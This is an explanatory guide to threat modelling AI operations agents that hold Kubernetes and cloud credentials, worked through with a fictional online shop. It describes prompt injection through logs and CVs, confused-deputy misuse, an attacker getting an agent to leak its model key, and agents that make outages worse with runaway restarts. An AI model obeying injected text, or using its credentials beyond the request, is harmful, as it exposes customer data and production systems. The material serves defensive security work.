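# Threat modelling for AI agents that hold cloud and Kubernetes credentials

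## What an operations agent is and what its credentials allow

An operations agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing and calling tools to inspect or change a company's computer systems. Companies give these agents work that on-call engineers used to do, such as reading logs after an alarm, finding the cause of a fault or restarting a service. Amazon sells one called AWS DevOps Agent, and Microsoft sells one called Azure SRE Agent. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) describes the open-source tools K8sGPT, which scans a system and explains its faults, and HolmesGPT, which investigates alerts by following a team's runbooks. All these agents and tools need credentials, which are the tokens and keys a system uses to recognise a principal. A principal is any person, program or agent that a system can identify and grant permissions to.

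Many operations agents work on Kubernetes, open-source software that runs a company's programs on a group of machines called a cluster. Each machine is a node, and each running copy of a program is a pod. Namespaces divide the cluster's objects into named groups. People and programs change a cluster by sending requests to its API server, which keeps the record of what should be running.

Threat modelling means working out in advance what an attacker could do to a system. The defender starts by writing down what needs protecting, what abilities an attacker might have and which parts of the system to trust. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) presents a threat model for agents on Kubernetes. The assets to protect include credentials and the audit trail, one of the attackers can only write text that the agent will later read, and the agent's AI model is treated as untrusted.

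Much of threat modelling is finding trust relationships, which are permissions or data flows through which control of one component gives influence over another. For example, AWS warns that when a customer connects an outside tool to AWS DevOps Agent, the agent implicitly trusts everybody who uses that tool. An attack path is a chain of trust relationships that leads from a compromised component to something valuable.

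### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, so an ordinary program connects it to tools. The program sends the model a goal and a description of each available tool, and the model outputs the name of a tool and the arguments for it. A tool server, which is a separate program that usually holds the credentials for the call, then carries out the call, often over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. The first program adds the result to the text gathered so far (the context) and sends all of it back to the model, which outputs the next call. This repeats until the model's output indicates that the goal is met.

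Suppose an agent is asked to find out why a website is slow. It first fetches recent log lines. These show database timeouts, so it then fetches the database's load. The agent chose that second step based on the log lines; nobody programmed it. Agents are useful because tool results can steer them, but this also gives anyone who can write into a tool result some influence over the agent's next action. Podala Narasimha points to two further properties that matter for security. The choice of tool and arguments stays open until the call is made, and many agents carry memory from one session to the next, so a single piece of hostile text can keep having effects.

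Prompt injection is text placed where an agent will read it and written so that the agent treats it as an instruction. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One applicant hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. An operations agent might encounter injected text in a log line, a support ticket or a label on a cloud resource.

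SQL injection was a similar weakness in databases, and programmers learned to prevent it by sending commands and data separately. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that language models will ever get an equivalent fix. A model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from all the text before it, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. Filters and training can lower the odds of a successful injection. AWS DevOps Agent runs on models with classifiers for this purpose, but AWS also withholds every built-in tool that changes a resource, except those that open tickets and support cases. Withholding tools is more dependable than using classifiers, because an injection that gets past a classifier still can't make the agent use a tool it doesn't have.

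### How an agent differs from a controller and from a human operator

Kubernetes has always contained programs that change a cluster unattended. A controller compares the desired state recorded in the API server with what is running and corrects any difference. If the desired state is three copies of a web server and one crashes, a controller starts another. Controllers can hold broad permissions, but their behaviour is fixed by code, which an engineer can read to see how they use those permissions.

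An agent lacks this second limit. Podala Narasimha writes that its behaviour depends on the model, the prompt and every piece of content that enters the context during a task. Much of that content doesn't exist yet when the company reviews the agent, so the credentials set the only reliable upper bound on what the agent might do. This unpredictability also makes it hard to follow the usual advice to grant each program only the access it needs, known as least privilege. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask industry how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions might not be fully predictable at deployment.

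Human operators are also unpredictable and often hold more permissions than any agent, but they have a fairly good sense of who is giving them orders. An engineer who found an instruction in a log to shut down the checkout page would suspect a prank or an intrusion, while an agent might comply. The difference is one of degree, since people also fall for forged messages. Agents can also do damage with no attacker present. In one of Podala Narasimha's cases, an agent makes an outage worse by repeatedly restarting a service when the real fault is in a database.

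### How Kubernetes decides on a request

The Kubernetes documentation describes three checks that the API server applies in order.

Authentication identifies the principal making a request, usually from a token or a certificate. Authorisation then checks whether a rule allows that principal to take the requested action on the object. In the documentation's example, a user named Bob may read pods in one namespace, but the API server refuses his requests to change pods there or read pods in another namespace. The rules are usually defined through role-based access control (RBAC), in which a role lists permitted actions on kinds of object and a binding grants the role to a principal.

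Admission comes last and examines the content of the change. Podala Narasimha gives an example of a limit that RBAC cannot enforce but an admission policy can, which is to let a principal change how many copies of a program run without letting it set the number to zero. A single rejection at admission stops a request, whereas approval from any one configured module is enough to pass authorisation.

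Admission control does not act on read requests. This matters for agents, which spend most of their time reading. Kubernetes keeps passwords and tokens in secret objects, and if a principal's role allows reading them, only a narrower role can prevent it, because admission policies don't apply.

Programs get their identity from a ServiceAccount, an object that belongs to one namespace. Kubernetes' *Service Accounts* explains that human users have no such object; their accounts normally exist outside the cluster. If a pod's creator names no ServiceAccount, Kubernetes assigns the namespace's default one, which starts with almost no permissions. Kubernetes then places a token for that ServiceAccount in the pod as a file, unless the creator turns this off.

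The token is a signed statement that names the namespace, the ServiceAccount and the pod. According to Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts*, it lasts one hour by default, Kubernetes renews it before it expires, and the API server rejects it once the pod is gone. While valid, it works for anyone who presents it. The API server checks the signature, the expiry time and the intended recipient, but none of these checks distinguishes the original program from someone who copied the file. An administrator can also create a secret object with a token that never expires. The Kubernetes documentation advises against this where short-lived tokens would do.

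### How a ServiceAccount token becomes cloud credentials

A pod often needs something outside the cluster, such as a file in cloud storage. The cloud has its own permissions, commonly grouped into cloud roles that a program or person can take on for a limited time. Workload identity federation exchanges the pod's ServiceAccount token for short-lived cloud credentials.

Google Cloud's *About Workload Identity Federation for GKE* describes how a pod gets cloud credentials on Google's managed Kubernetes. A program in the pod requests credentials from a local address on its node. A metadata server that Google installs on every node intercepts the request and obtains a ServiceAccount token for that pod from the API server. It then exchanges the token at Google's Security Token Service for a cloud access token, valid for an hour by default. AWS's *IAM roles for service accounts* describes a method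 for Amazon's managed Kubernetes in which the pod's own software presents the ServiceAccount token and receives temporary credentials for a cloud role. AWS's *Understand how EKS Pod Identity works* describes a second method, in which a small program on each node fetches the credentials.

With federation, companies don't have to store permanent cloud keys in pods, but a permission in one system can also grant a permission in the other. In an example from Google Cloud, every pod using the ServiceAccount "database-reader" can read a storage bucket. Anyone who can start a pod under that ServiceAccount can therefore read the bucket, even though no Kubernetes rule refers to it. Deleting a pod also doesn't always revoke its token outside the cluster. According to the Kubernetes documentation, an outside service that validates the token without checking with the API server will accept it until it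 expires.

Nodes have their own cloud credentials, which programs running on the node can obtain from a local address called the instance metadata service. AWS warns that unless an administrator restricts access to this address, a pod's containers can obtain the node's cloud role as well as their own, and may be able to reach the roles of other pods on the node. Google's metadata server blocks this route for ordinary pods but not for pods that share the node's network.

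### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program with broad permissions that can be steered into using them for someone who lacks them. In Norman Hardy's original case, from 1988, a compiler on a shared computer could write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. A user with no access to that directory asked the compiler to save its output under the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler had permission, so it overwrote the billing records.

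An agent that serves a whole department is in much the same position as the compiler. An engineer who isn't allowed to access production systems can ask the agent to do it, and the request succeeds if the tool server uses its own permissions rather than the engineer's. The engineer doesn't need prompt injection for this, but injection gives the same opportunity to people who can't talk to the agent.

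*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and other national security agencies, lists privilege first among its risks. TechInformed recounts the guidance's confused-deputy scenario, in which a low-privileged actor manipulates a trusted agent and the audit logs look legitimate because the action ran under the agent's identity. Designers can repair an ordinary confused deputy such as Hardy's compiler, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

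### An on-call agent for an online shop

A fictional online shop runs on Kubernetes in a public cloud and has given its first-line on-call work to an agent. The parts of this example are ordinary.

| Part | What it does | Credentials and access |
|---|---|---|
| Public web pod | Serves the shop's pages to anyone on the internet and logs each visit | A ServiceAccount with no added permissions |
| Log store | Collects log lines from every pod | Accepts reads from the Kubernetes tool server |
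| Agent | Runs the loop and talks to the engineers | A cloud role that can call the model and nothing else |
| Kubernetes tool server | Reads pods and logs; edits and restarts programs in the shop's namespace; proposes configuration changes | Its own ServiceAccount, and a repository token that can propose changes but not merge them |
| Cloud tool server | Reads load figures and stored files | A cloud role, obtained through federation, that can read all storage in the account |
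| Deployment repository | Holds the cluster's intended configuration in Git | Accepts merges from approvers |
| GitOps controller | Makes the cluster match the repository | A ServiceAccount that can change nearly every object in the cluster |
| Instance metadata service | Supplies each node's cloud credentials | Open to every pod, since nobody has restricted it |
| Secret object | Left over in the shop's namespace from an old migration | Contains an administrator token for the cluster that never expires |
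| Customer-data bucket | Stores names, addresses and orders | Readable by the cloud tool server's role |

Forty engineers may make requests of the agent, and six people may approve changes. Azure SRE Agent has a similar division. According to Microsoft's *User roles*, a Standard User can chat and request actions, but only an Administrator can approve them. In the shop, lasting changes go through the repository. For a direct change, such as a restart, the agent's own program waits for approval before it calls the tool server, but the API server does not enforce that wait.

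One afternoon an engineer asks why the checkout page keeps failing. Nobody in the story has bad intentions.

1. The engineer signs in with a personal company account, which shows the agent's program that this is one of the forty.
2. The agent's program sends the question and the tool descriptions to the model, using the agent's own cloud role.
3. The model asks for the state of the checkout pods and their recent logs. The Kubernetes tool server fetches both with its own ServiceAccount token. The API server authenticates and authorises its part of the request, and admission plays no role because this is a read. The logs show a program running out of memory. They also contain web addresses that visitors typed, so text from strangers has now reached the model.
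4. To rule out the database, the model asks for its load. The cloud tool server exchanges its ServiceAccount token for its cloud role and reads the figures, which are normal.
5. The model proposes to double the program's memory limit, from 512 megabytes to one gigabyte. The Kubernetes tool server submits the change to the deployment repository with its repository token.
6. An approver reads the change and merges it under a personal repository account.
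7. The GitOps controller picks up the new configuration and sends it to the API server under its own ServiceAccount. This time all three checks apply.
8. The Kubernetes tool server reads the pods' state once more with its own token, and the agent tells the engineer that the page works again.

None of these tool credentials had to pass through the model. Microsoft's *Security overview* describes the same separation in Azure SRE Agent, where an isolated service issues a short-lived token for each tool call and the agent receives only the result. Microsoft writes that this design makes credential theft structurally impossible, but an agent can still misuse a token it never sees by asking a tool server to act with it.

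The engineer's credential appeared only in the first step. The API server logs the memory change under the GitOps controller's identity and the reads under the Kubernetes tool server's, so an investigator must work out who made the request from the chat and the repository's history. Azure SRE Agent also acts under its own identity by default. According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, it uses a person's permissions only when its own are insufficient, and then only an administrator's, for a single operation. In Podala Narasimha's design, the tool server receives a token that names both the user and the agent. Under this form of delegated authority, the engineer's own permissions would limit what the agent could do.

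## Setting the assumptions and listing every identity and credential

A threat model starts with deciding what to protect. For the online shop, customers' data matters most, followed by a working checkout page. Podala Narasimha lists five kinds of asset for an agent on Kubernetes: the cluster's programs and their configuration, the credentials that the agent or its tools can reach, confidential data that the tools can see, the audit trail, and the agent's memory. A team could easily overlook the memory, where hostile text can persist between sessions.

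### Who or what could cause harm

It helps to describe adversaries by what they can do instead of who they are, because a criminal group and a teenager who can both get text into a log pose the same problem for the agent. Podala Narasimha distinguishes five capabilities, which can combine.

| Capability | What it would mean in the shop |
|---|---|
| Content injection: the attacker controls some text that the agent will read | A visitor types an instruction into a web address, and the public web pod logs it |
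| A malicious or compromised tool server | An attacker takes over the cloud tool server and changes its results or the descriptions of its tools |
| Malicious generated code | Injected text influences a script that the agent writes and runs (the shop's agent can't run scripts, so this doesn't apply yet) |
| A low-privilege insider | One of the forty engineers uses the agent to read customer data that the engineer's own account can't open |
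| Benign failure | The agent misreads a fault and makes it worse, with no attacker involved |

Benign failure belongs on the list because the damage is the same whether or not somebody intended it. Podala Narasimha considers runaway loops, such as an agent that keeps restarting a service, the most likely harm in practice because they require no adversary, though this is a judgement rather than a measurement. A team that plans only for attackers might never limit how many times the agent can restart a service in an hour.

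The five capabilities have no separate entry for an outsider who steals a credential and uses it without interacting with the agent, although one of the paper's controls accounts for stolen tokens. The shop should add this case explicitly, because much of the 2026 evidence on real intrusions is about stolen credentials.

Podala Narasimha then sorts the possible harms into ten threat classes. With the shop's details filled in, they look like this.

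| Threat class | Example in the shop |
|---|---|
| Goal hijack through prompt injection | A log line tells the agent to shut down the checkout |
| Tool misuse | The agent uses a permitted editing tool to set the number of checkout pods to zero |
| Confused deputy | The agent reads a file for an engineer who has no right to it |
| Tool supply chain | An outside tool server changes its tool description after the team has approved it |
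| Untrusted code execution | A script written by the agent reads a token from the pod it runs in |
| Theft of data and credentials | The agent sends log contents to an address that an attacker controls |
| Memory poisoning | The agent saves injected text as a lesson from a past incident |
| Runaway action | The agent restarts the checkout repeatedly while the database is at fault |
| Spoofing between agents | A rogue agent poses as a trusted one |
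| Untraceable action | The logs name a tool server, and nobody can tell which engineer made the request |

Two of these don't apply to the shop today, because its agent runs no code and talks to no other agents. Marking them as inactive is better than deleting them, since a product update could enable either feature.

### What the common frameworks find and miss

Several established frameworks could replace this list. Two of the shop's problems, a log line that contains an instruction and the administrator token left over from an old migration, are a fair test of them.

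STRIDE is a Microsoft method that predates AI agents. Analysts check each component and data flow for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. It works well for the leftover token, because whoever reads the secret object gains an administrator's privileges. It works less well for the log line. The visitor sent that web address, the web pod recorded it accurately and the tool server returned it unchanged, so a search for spoofing or tampering finds nothing. An analyst who already knows about prompt injection could file it under elevation of privilege, but the method wouldn't lead a newcomer to do so.

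The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which the software-security nonprofit OWASP published in December 2025, puts goal hijack first, so a team using it would find the log line at once. Its entry on identity and privilege abuse should also prompt the team to check the agent's own credentials. An old migration token that no agent uses is easier to overlook, and OWASP's separate Kubernetes list covers it better. According to *OWASP Top 10 Kubernetes Security Risks Explained* (McDaniel, 2026), that list ranks overly permissive authorisation second and secrets management failures third.

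MAESTRO, a method from the Cloud Security Alliance, divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model to the ecosystem of agents around it. Analysts look for threats within each layer and between layers. Looking between layers suits the log line, which starts in the infrastructure and takes effect in the model. However, most of the shop's parts belong to the infrastructure layer, and the layers don't help much to distinguish a dangerous ServiceAccount from a harmless one.

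MITRE ATLAS catalogues the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue for ordinary intrusions. Both describe attacks as sequences of steps, which helps in planning detection. ATT&CK may be enough for stolen cloud credentials. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, maps a common Kubernetes attack onto four ATT&CK entries: credentials found in files, use of a valid cloud account, deployment of a container and hijacking of computing resources. None of these steps involves a language model. Because both catalogues list attackers' techniques, neither easily covers an agent that breaks the checkout by mistake. OWASP's agentic list comes closer, with an entry on cascading failures.

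A small team doesn't need all four frameworks. Podala Narasimha's ten classes cover the agent in some detail, and STRIDE is a reasonable check on the tool servers and controllers around it. The shop's team won't discover the migration token by applying any of these frameworks, so it has to check which credentials exist.

### Which components to trust

Trusting a component in a threat model means accepting that the other defences may fail if that component does. Podala Narasimha trusts the Kubernetes control plane (the API server and the programs that run the cluster), the nodes' kernel and container software, the policy engines, the identity provider and an agent gateway. The gateway, which the shop doesn't have, is a service between agents and tool servers that authenticates, authorises and logs each call. The untrusted parts are the model, the agent's program, everything in its context,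 any code it generates, and tool descriptions from servers outside an approved registry.

Trusted components need checking too. Kyverno, a popular policy engine, holds broad permissions across the whole cluster so that it can enforce admission policies. Cohen's *How a URL Parser Differential Broke Kyverno’s Namespace Isolation* describes a flaw that let a user confined to one namespace use Kyverno's permissions to reach data in others. The user needed only the right to write Kyverno policies in their own namespace. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10, and Akamai, Cohen's employer, estimated that 4% of enterprise networks were running vulnerable copies. Version 1.19.2 fixes it. Before the fix, a company that let only its platform team write policies would have been much less exposed to attacks by its other users.

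Trusted components belong in the credential inventory too, and the fewer there are, the better. The shop's list of trusted components should include its GitOps controller, which can change nearly every object in the cluster. If an attacker takes over that controller, no limit on the agent will help.

### Assuming that an attacker controls the model

Podala Narasimha's most consequential assumption is that once an injection succeeds, the attacker fully controls which tools the agent calls and with what arguments from then on. The paper calls this its central modelling choice. Under this assumption, every defence has to work even if the attacker controls the model's entire output.

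This probably overstates what most injections achieve. An attacker who plants text in a log usually can't see how the agent responds, doesn't know exactly which tools it has, and can't correct a failed step. The engineer's request and any training the model has had against injection also make it less likely to follow the planted text. A single simple instruction might therefore work where a ten-step plan would fail.

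There are still good reasons to plan for full control. An attacker may get many attempts for almost nothing. Suppose each injection the agent reads has an independent 1% chance of working. After the agent has read 200, the chance that at least one has worked is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that resists a certain wording once will often resist it again, but an attacker can vary the wording. Companies also change models, sometimes without much notice. Permissions stay the same when that happens, but a defence that depended on the old model's behaviour would need testing again.

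Podala Narasimha cites benchmark studies in which agents with tools remained susceptible to injection even with model-level defences, but also writes that models are getting more robust. The paper reports no attack rates of its own. It proposes an experiment based on AgentDojo, a 2024 test that pairs an ordinary task for the agent with an injected task for the attacker. The Kubernetes version would hide injections in logs, tickets, labels and tool descriptions. It would measure how often the agent completed each kind of task with no defences, with prompt-level defences only, with each infrastructure control alone and with all defences on. These results would be more useful to the shop than a model's general safety score, because a model that resists a hostile email may not resist a hostile log line.

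For some harms, a model's resistance to injected text is one of the few defences available. An admission policy can stop the agent from scaling the checkout pods to zero, but it can't determine whether a permitted restart is wise. Injected text could also lead the agent to write a misleading incident summary or propose a subtly wrong configuration change, and the only defences against that are the model's resistance and a careful reviewer. A model that makes fewer mistakes also causes fewer failures when no injection is involved.

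Assuming the worst also has drawbacks. Approval steps slow down repairs, and people who approve dozens of harmless requests a day stop reading them carefully. A sensible compromise is to assume that the attacker has full control when working out what an agent could reach, but to take the model's measured resistance into account when estimating how often an attacker might gain that control. Preferably, the measurements should come from tests on the kinds of text that the team's own agent reads.

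### How quickly an attacker can act

The time an attacker needs determines which defences can help. A weekly review of permissions can find old credentials, but it can't interrupt an intrusion that takes an afternoon.

Google published two relevant reports in the autumn of 2026. The earlier one, summarised in Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), describes an attacker who broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure. The attacker used an AI coding chatbot and a set of written instructions for agents to plan, build and run a credential-harvesting campaign in less than six hours. The campaign compromised thousands of credentials belonging to third parties. The agents scanned for weaknesses, fixed technical problems and rotated network addresses without manual help. Because the traffic came from legitimate addresses in the victim's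 own cloud, blocking known bad addresses would have done little to protect the third parties.

The six hours include building the tools as well as using them, so an attacker's preparation no longer gives a defender much time. The total doesn't show how long an attacker needs to get from one stolen credential to the next. At that point Google had not seen attackers run fully autonomous operations against real targets.

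By November, investigators had found an exposed server with a system of several agents that compared the code of popular web applications before and after a security patch, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). The system found the flaw that the patch had fixed, then wrote and launched an attack with no human involved. The same report describes attackers using open-source agent frameworks made for penetration testing, which is authorised testing of a system's defences. One of these frameworks, ARTEX, led to an FBI alert. Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months of its November report, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*.

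Google's analysts write that these frameworks currently favour speed over stealth and leave recognisable traces, so monitoring can work if a person or program responds quickly enough. The analysts expect the frameworks to become stealthier.

The shop's team can assume from this that attackers may test and use a leaked credential within hours, and that a published patch for a trusted component may lead to working attacks before the next maintenance window. A token that lasts one hour is much better than one that never expires, because a stolen copy soon stops working. An automated attacker can still do a lot in an hour, but limiting the token's scope reduces the damage possible in that time.

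### Building the inventory

An inventory needs one row for each credential that the agent, its tool servers or their neighbours can use. Five pieces of information are worth recording for each credential.

- Owner: the person or team who would notice if the credential stopped working and who can revoke it.
- Lifetime: how long a stolen copy would keep working, and whether anything renews it.
- Scope: the actions and objects that the credential covers.
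- Issuer: everyone who can create a new copy of the credential, or cause a system to create one.
- Other users: every other program or person that relies on it.

Teams tend to forget to list who can issue each credential. For example, anyone who can start a pod under a ServiceAccount can obtain its token without stealing it. The list of what else uses each credential matters during an emergency. If the agent shares a token with two other programs, revoking it to stop the agent would also stop the other two, so an on-call engineer may hesitate.

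ServiceAccounts are the easiest place to start because the API server holds a complete list of them. For each pod connected with the agent, the team notes which account it uses, whether Kubernetes places a token in the pod and which roles the account has. *Kubernetes attack surface explodes* (van Klinken, 2026) reports that Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, saw suspicious events that could indicate token theft in 22% of cloud environments in 2025. In one confirmed intrusion at a cryptocurrency exchange, attackers used a developer's cloud session to start a pod in the production cluster, where they obtained the token of a deployment system with administrative permissions. An inventory row listing who could start pods under that account would have shown the problem in advance, and a narrower role for the deployment system would have limited the damage.

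The team next lists the cloud roles. For each role, it has to find out which ServiceAccounts can obtain it and where that link is defined, since whoever can edit the link can widen the agent's access. Podala Narasimha points out that the location differs between providers. Amazon's managed Kubernetes defines the link in an association in the cluster service or a trust policy on the cloud role, while Google's uses a cloud permission policy that names the ServiceAccount. The paper recommends that the platform team own these links in every case, so that an agent with write access to its own namespace can't give itself more cloud permissions.

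Credentials in files, container images, environment variables and build pipelines take longer to find, because no single system lists them. In autumn 2025, GitGuardian searched public GitHub repositories and public images on Docker Hub, a site for sharing container images, and tested each Kubernetes credential it found. The credentials gave access to 44 active clusters, one with more than 200 nodes. Thirty percent of the clusters had been exposed for over two years. Only 10% of the leaked credentials had been removed from where they first appeared.

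Nearly all the working ServiceAccount tokens came from Docker Hub, while client certificates tended to come from GitHub. GitGuardian says this is because people accidentally commit configuration files containing certificates, while build systems copy tokens into images. Only the older kind of ServiceAccount token, which is kept in a Secret object like the shop's migration token, has no expiry date by default, although GitGuardian says this of ServiceAccount tokens in general.

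One leak can lead to several others. A token from a public image gave GitGuardian's researchers access to a cluster, the cluster's secrets contained passwords for image registries, and those passwords opened private images and private GitHub organisations. Across GitGuardian's whole search, registry credentials gave access to 730 private GitHub repositories. A team listing its own credentials should therefore search its build pipelines as well as the cluster. McDaniel describes a campaign called GhostAction that targeted 2,577 secret values in 772 repositories through their automated build jobs.

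Scanners can help find credentials but can't supply everything the inventory should record about them. Binarly's *Containers Don't Keep Secrets* (2026) reports 199 confirmed working credentials in public container images, 81 of them for the AI services OpenAI, Hugging Face and Anthropic. The tests changed nothing on the remote systems, and they usually couldn't establish who owned a credential or everything it allowed. A company that tested its own images this way would learn which credentials still worked, but would then have to ask its engineers for the missing details about ownership and access.

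If an engineer writes a password directly into an environment variable in a pod's definition, anyone with permission to read pods can see it, even without permission to read secrets. This matters for agents because reading pods is one of the first permissions a company gives an operations agent.

The tokens that tool servers hold deserve a separate search because they give the agent most of its access outside the cluster. Some allow more than their purpose suggests. GitGuardian notes that a GitHub token used by a cluster to fetch images from GitHub's registry can also work on GitHub's main interface, where it may list private repositories. The key for the model itself also belongs on the list. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* describes a case at METR, an AI research organisation, in which an attacker found an exposed agent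 dashboard and got the agent to reveal its model provider's key. The attacker used the key for about three weeks, and METR estimated the value of the credits at about $600,000. The agent could not have disclosed the key if a separate program had kept it out of the agent's reach. The shop avoids this problem by giving its agent a cloud role for calling the model instead of a permanent key.

Platform defaults are permissions that come with a product, so perhaps nobody in the company remembers granting them. In the shop, every pod can reach the instance metadata service, including the public web pod, so the node's cloud role needs its own row. Other defaults are granted to built-in groups. *Guarding the gates* (McCune and Savla, 2026) examined more than 65,000 clusters for dangerous permissions granted to groups such as "system:authenticated", which contains every authenticated principal. The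 agent's ServiceAccount receives any permission granted to that group even if no binding names the account, so searching only for the account's name will miss those permissions.

Add-ons can also place powerful credentials on nodes. When Palo Alto Networks reviewed popular Kubernetes platforms in 2022, it found that 62.5% of them put privileged credentials on every node. In half of the platforms, an attacker who escaped from one container to its node could take over the cluster. Vendors have had four years to change this, so the figures may be out of date, but they are still a reason to check a platform.

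### Declared and effective permissions

The scope column needs two entries, one for declared permissions and one for effective permissions. Declared permissions are those listed in a principal's roles. Effective permissions are everything the principal can do, directly or through other programs. Effective permissions are often broader, and they determine the blast radius, which is everything an attacker can reach from a component after compromising it.

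Tools that check RBAC rules mostly read the declared permissions. *Why your RBAC linter misses privilege escalation chains* (Giordano, 2026) gives the example of kube-linter, which flags administrator bindings, excessive access to secrets and rules that allow every action, but misses indirect chains. IBM's *Bloodhound-Kube* also describes how permissions that look harmless one at a time can form such chains. For example, a pod may use a ServiceAccount whose role allows it to read a secret containing another identity's credentials.

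Effective permissions can also extend from Kubernetes into the cloud. Google's Config Connector lets people manage Google Cloud by creating objects in a cluster. According to Varonis' *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, Kubernetes checks whether a user may create an object that represents a cloud permission, and Google Cloud checks whether Config Connector's own account may grant that permission. Neither system checks whether the user should be able to grant it. If Config Connector's account has broad enough permissions, a user whose role covers only a type of Kubernetes object can grant cloud permissions. The company can prevent this by restricting who may create such objects and limiting the account's permissions.

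The same gap appears in Kubernetes operators, which are controllers that install and manage a particular application. *OperTraitors* (Yakim, 2026) describes Unit 42's audit of operators using a tool called OperTraitor. The tool collects the RBAC rules of operators installed in a cluster or listed in OperatorHub, a public catalogue. A language model then compares each operator's permissions with what its documentation describes, and the tool turns the difference into a risk score. The audit found abandoned operators with excessive permissions still listed in the catalogue. Yakim attributes the excess to developers who grant broad permissions so that installation goes smoothly.

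The audit also led to the discovery of a vulnerability in Prometurbo, a component of IBM's resource management product Turbonomic, with a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. IBM's *Security Bulletin* says Prometurbo collects performance figures from a monitoring system and sends them to Turbonomic for analysis. But NVD's *CVE-2026-6389 Detail*, the official US record of the flaw, says the component could read every secret in the cluster, and that someone who compromised it or its ServiceAccount might take over the whole cluster. IBM has since fixed the flaw. Restricting the account to the few secrets it needed, if any, would have removed the danger.

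OperTraitor's comparison is a good model for the shop's inventory because asking why a program needs a permission often reveals permissions it doesn't need. However, documentation can be out of date, a language model can misread it, and the score doesn't cover what an operator might do on behalf of somebody else, even if it needs all of its permissions. *Breaking the Bulkhead* (2025) studied this last problem, known as the confused deputy problem, and found that over 14% of operators were potentially vulnerable to requests that made them act outside the requesting user's own namespace.

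### Four rows for the shop

The shop's full inventory would run to dozens of rows. These four cover credentials that the agent can use or reach.

| | Kubernetes tool server's ServiceAccount token | Cloud tool server's role | Repository token | Leftover administrator token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Platform team | Platform team | Developer tools team | Nobody |
| Lifetime | One hour, renewed automatically | One hour for each set of credentials, renewed on request | One year | Never expires |
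| Declared scope | Read pods and logs; edit and restart programs in the shop's namespace | Read load figures and all storage in the account | Propose configuration changes, but not merge them | Every action on every object in the cluster |
| Who can issue it | The API server, for anyone who can start a pod under this account | The cloud's token service, for any pod under the linked ServiceAccount | Repository administrators | Cluster administrators |
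| Who else uses it | No other program | No other program | A script that updates software versions | Unknown |
| Effective scope | Also every secret in the shop's namespace | Also the customer-data bucket and any credentials saved in stored files | Nearly any change to the cluster, if an approver merges it | Also the cloud role of any pod in the cluster |

The Kubernetes tool server's declared scope doesn't include secrets. But a principal that can edit a program in a namespace can also change which of the namespace's secrets the program loads, so the tool server can in effect reach the leftover administrator token. The tool server's credential is therefore about as dangerous as the most powerful one in the table, despite its modest declared permissions.

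The team should revoke the leftover token, but they don't know whether anything still depends on it. They can first search the API server's audit log for requests made under its identity. If there are none over a month or so, revoking it is probably safe. Any requests they do find come from either an undocumented program or an intruder.

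## Drawing the trust relationships and finding attack paths

An attacker can combine credentials that the inventory lists separately. To see these combinations, the team can draw the inventory as a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is a component, a credential or something worth protecting. Each arrow represents a trust relationship and points in the direction of influence, which is sometimes opposite to the direction of the request. For example, the shop's agent fetches lines from the log store, but the arrow runs from the log store to the agent because the lines can affect what the agent does next.

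### Three kinds of arrow

Some arrows mean that one component can act as another principal. The API server treats anyone who holds the leftover administrator token as an administrator. A confused deputy creates the same kind of arrow, though it is harder to see. *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (Shamir, 2026) describes agents in Microsoft's Copilot Studio that sign in to other services with the credentials of the person who made them. An employee who may only chat with such an agent can use its maker's access through it.

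Other arrows mean that one component can change what another runs. Anyone who can edit a program can decide how it uses its credentials, even without seeing them. Shamir describes a co-author who rewrites an agent's instructions while the agent keeps using another person's identity.

An arrow can also mean that one component supplies data that another reads. The supplier usually has little influence over the reader; a log store, for example, doesn't execute the lines it stores. The influence becomes strong when the reader acts on the data, as an agent does after a successful prompt injection.

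Arrows for data therefore need their own rule. If an attacker's text reaches a component that only stores it, the attacker can move on only to the people or components that read it. If the text reaches a component that acts on it, such as the agent or the GitOps controller, the attacker can follow every arrow leaving that component.

The shop's graph has eleven points and twelve arrows.

| From | To | Kind | Reason |
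|---|---|---|---|
| Public web pod | Log store | Supplies data | The pod logs the web addresses that visitors type |
| Log store | Agent | Supplies data | The agent reads logs to diagnose faults |
| Agent | Kubernetes tool server | Acts as | The tool server carries out the agent's calls under its own ServiceAccount |
| Kubernetes tool server | Secret object | Changes what runs | It can edit a program so that the program loads the secret |
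| Secret object | Cluster administration | Acts as | The token inside is an administrator's |
| Agent | Deployment repository | Supplies data | The agent proposes configuration changes |
| Deployment repository | GitOps controller | Changes what runs | The controller applies whatever an approver merges |
| GitOps controller | Cluster administration | Acts as | Its ServiceAccount can change nearly every object |
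| Agent | Cloud tool server | Acts as | The tool server carries out the agent's calls under its own cloud role |
| Cloud tool server | Customer data | Acts as | The role can read all storage in the account |
| Public web pod | Instance metadata service | Acts as | Any pod can obtain the node's cloud credentials there |
| Instance metadata service | Secret object | Acts as | The node's cloud role can read the namespace's secrets, another leftover from the migration |

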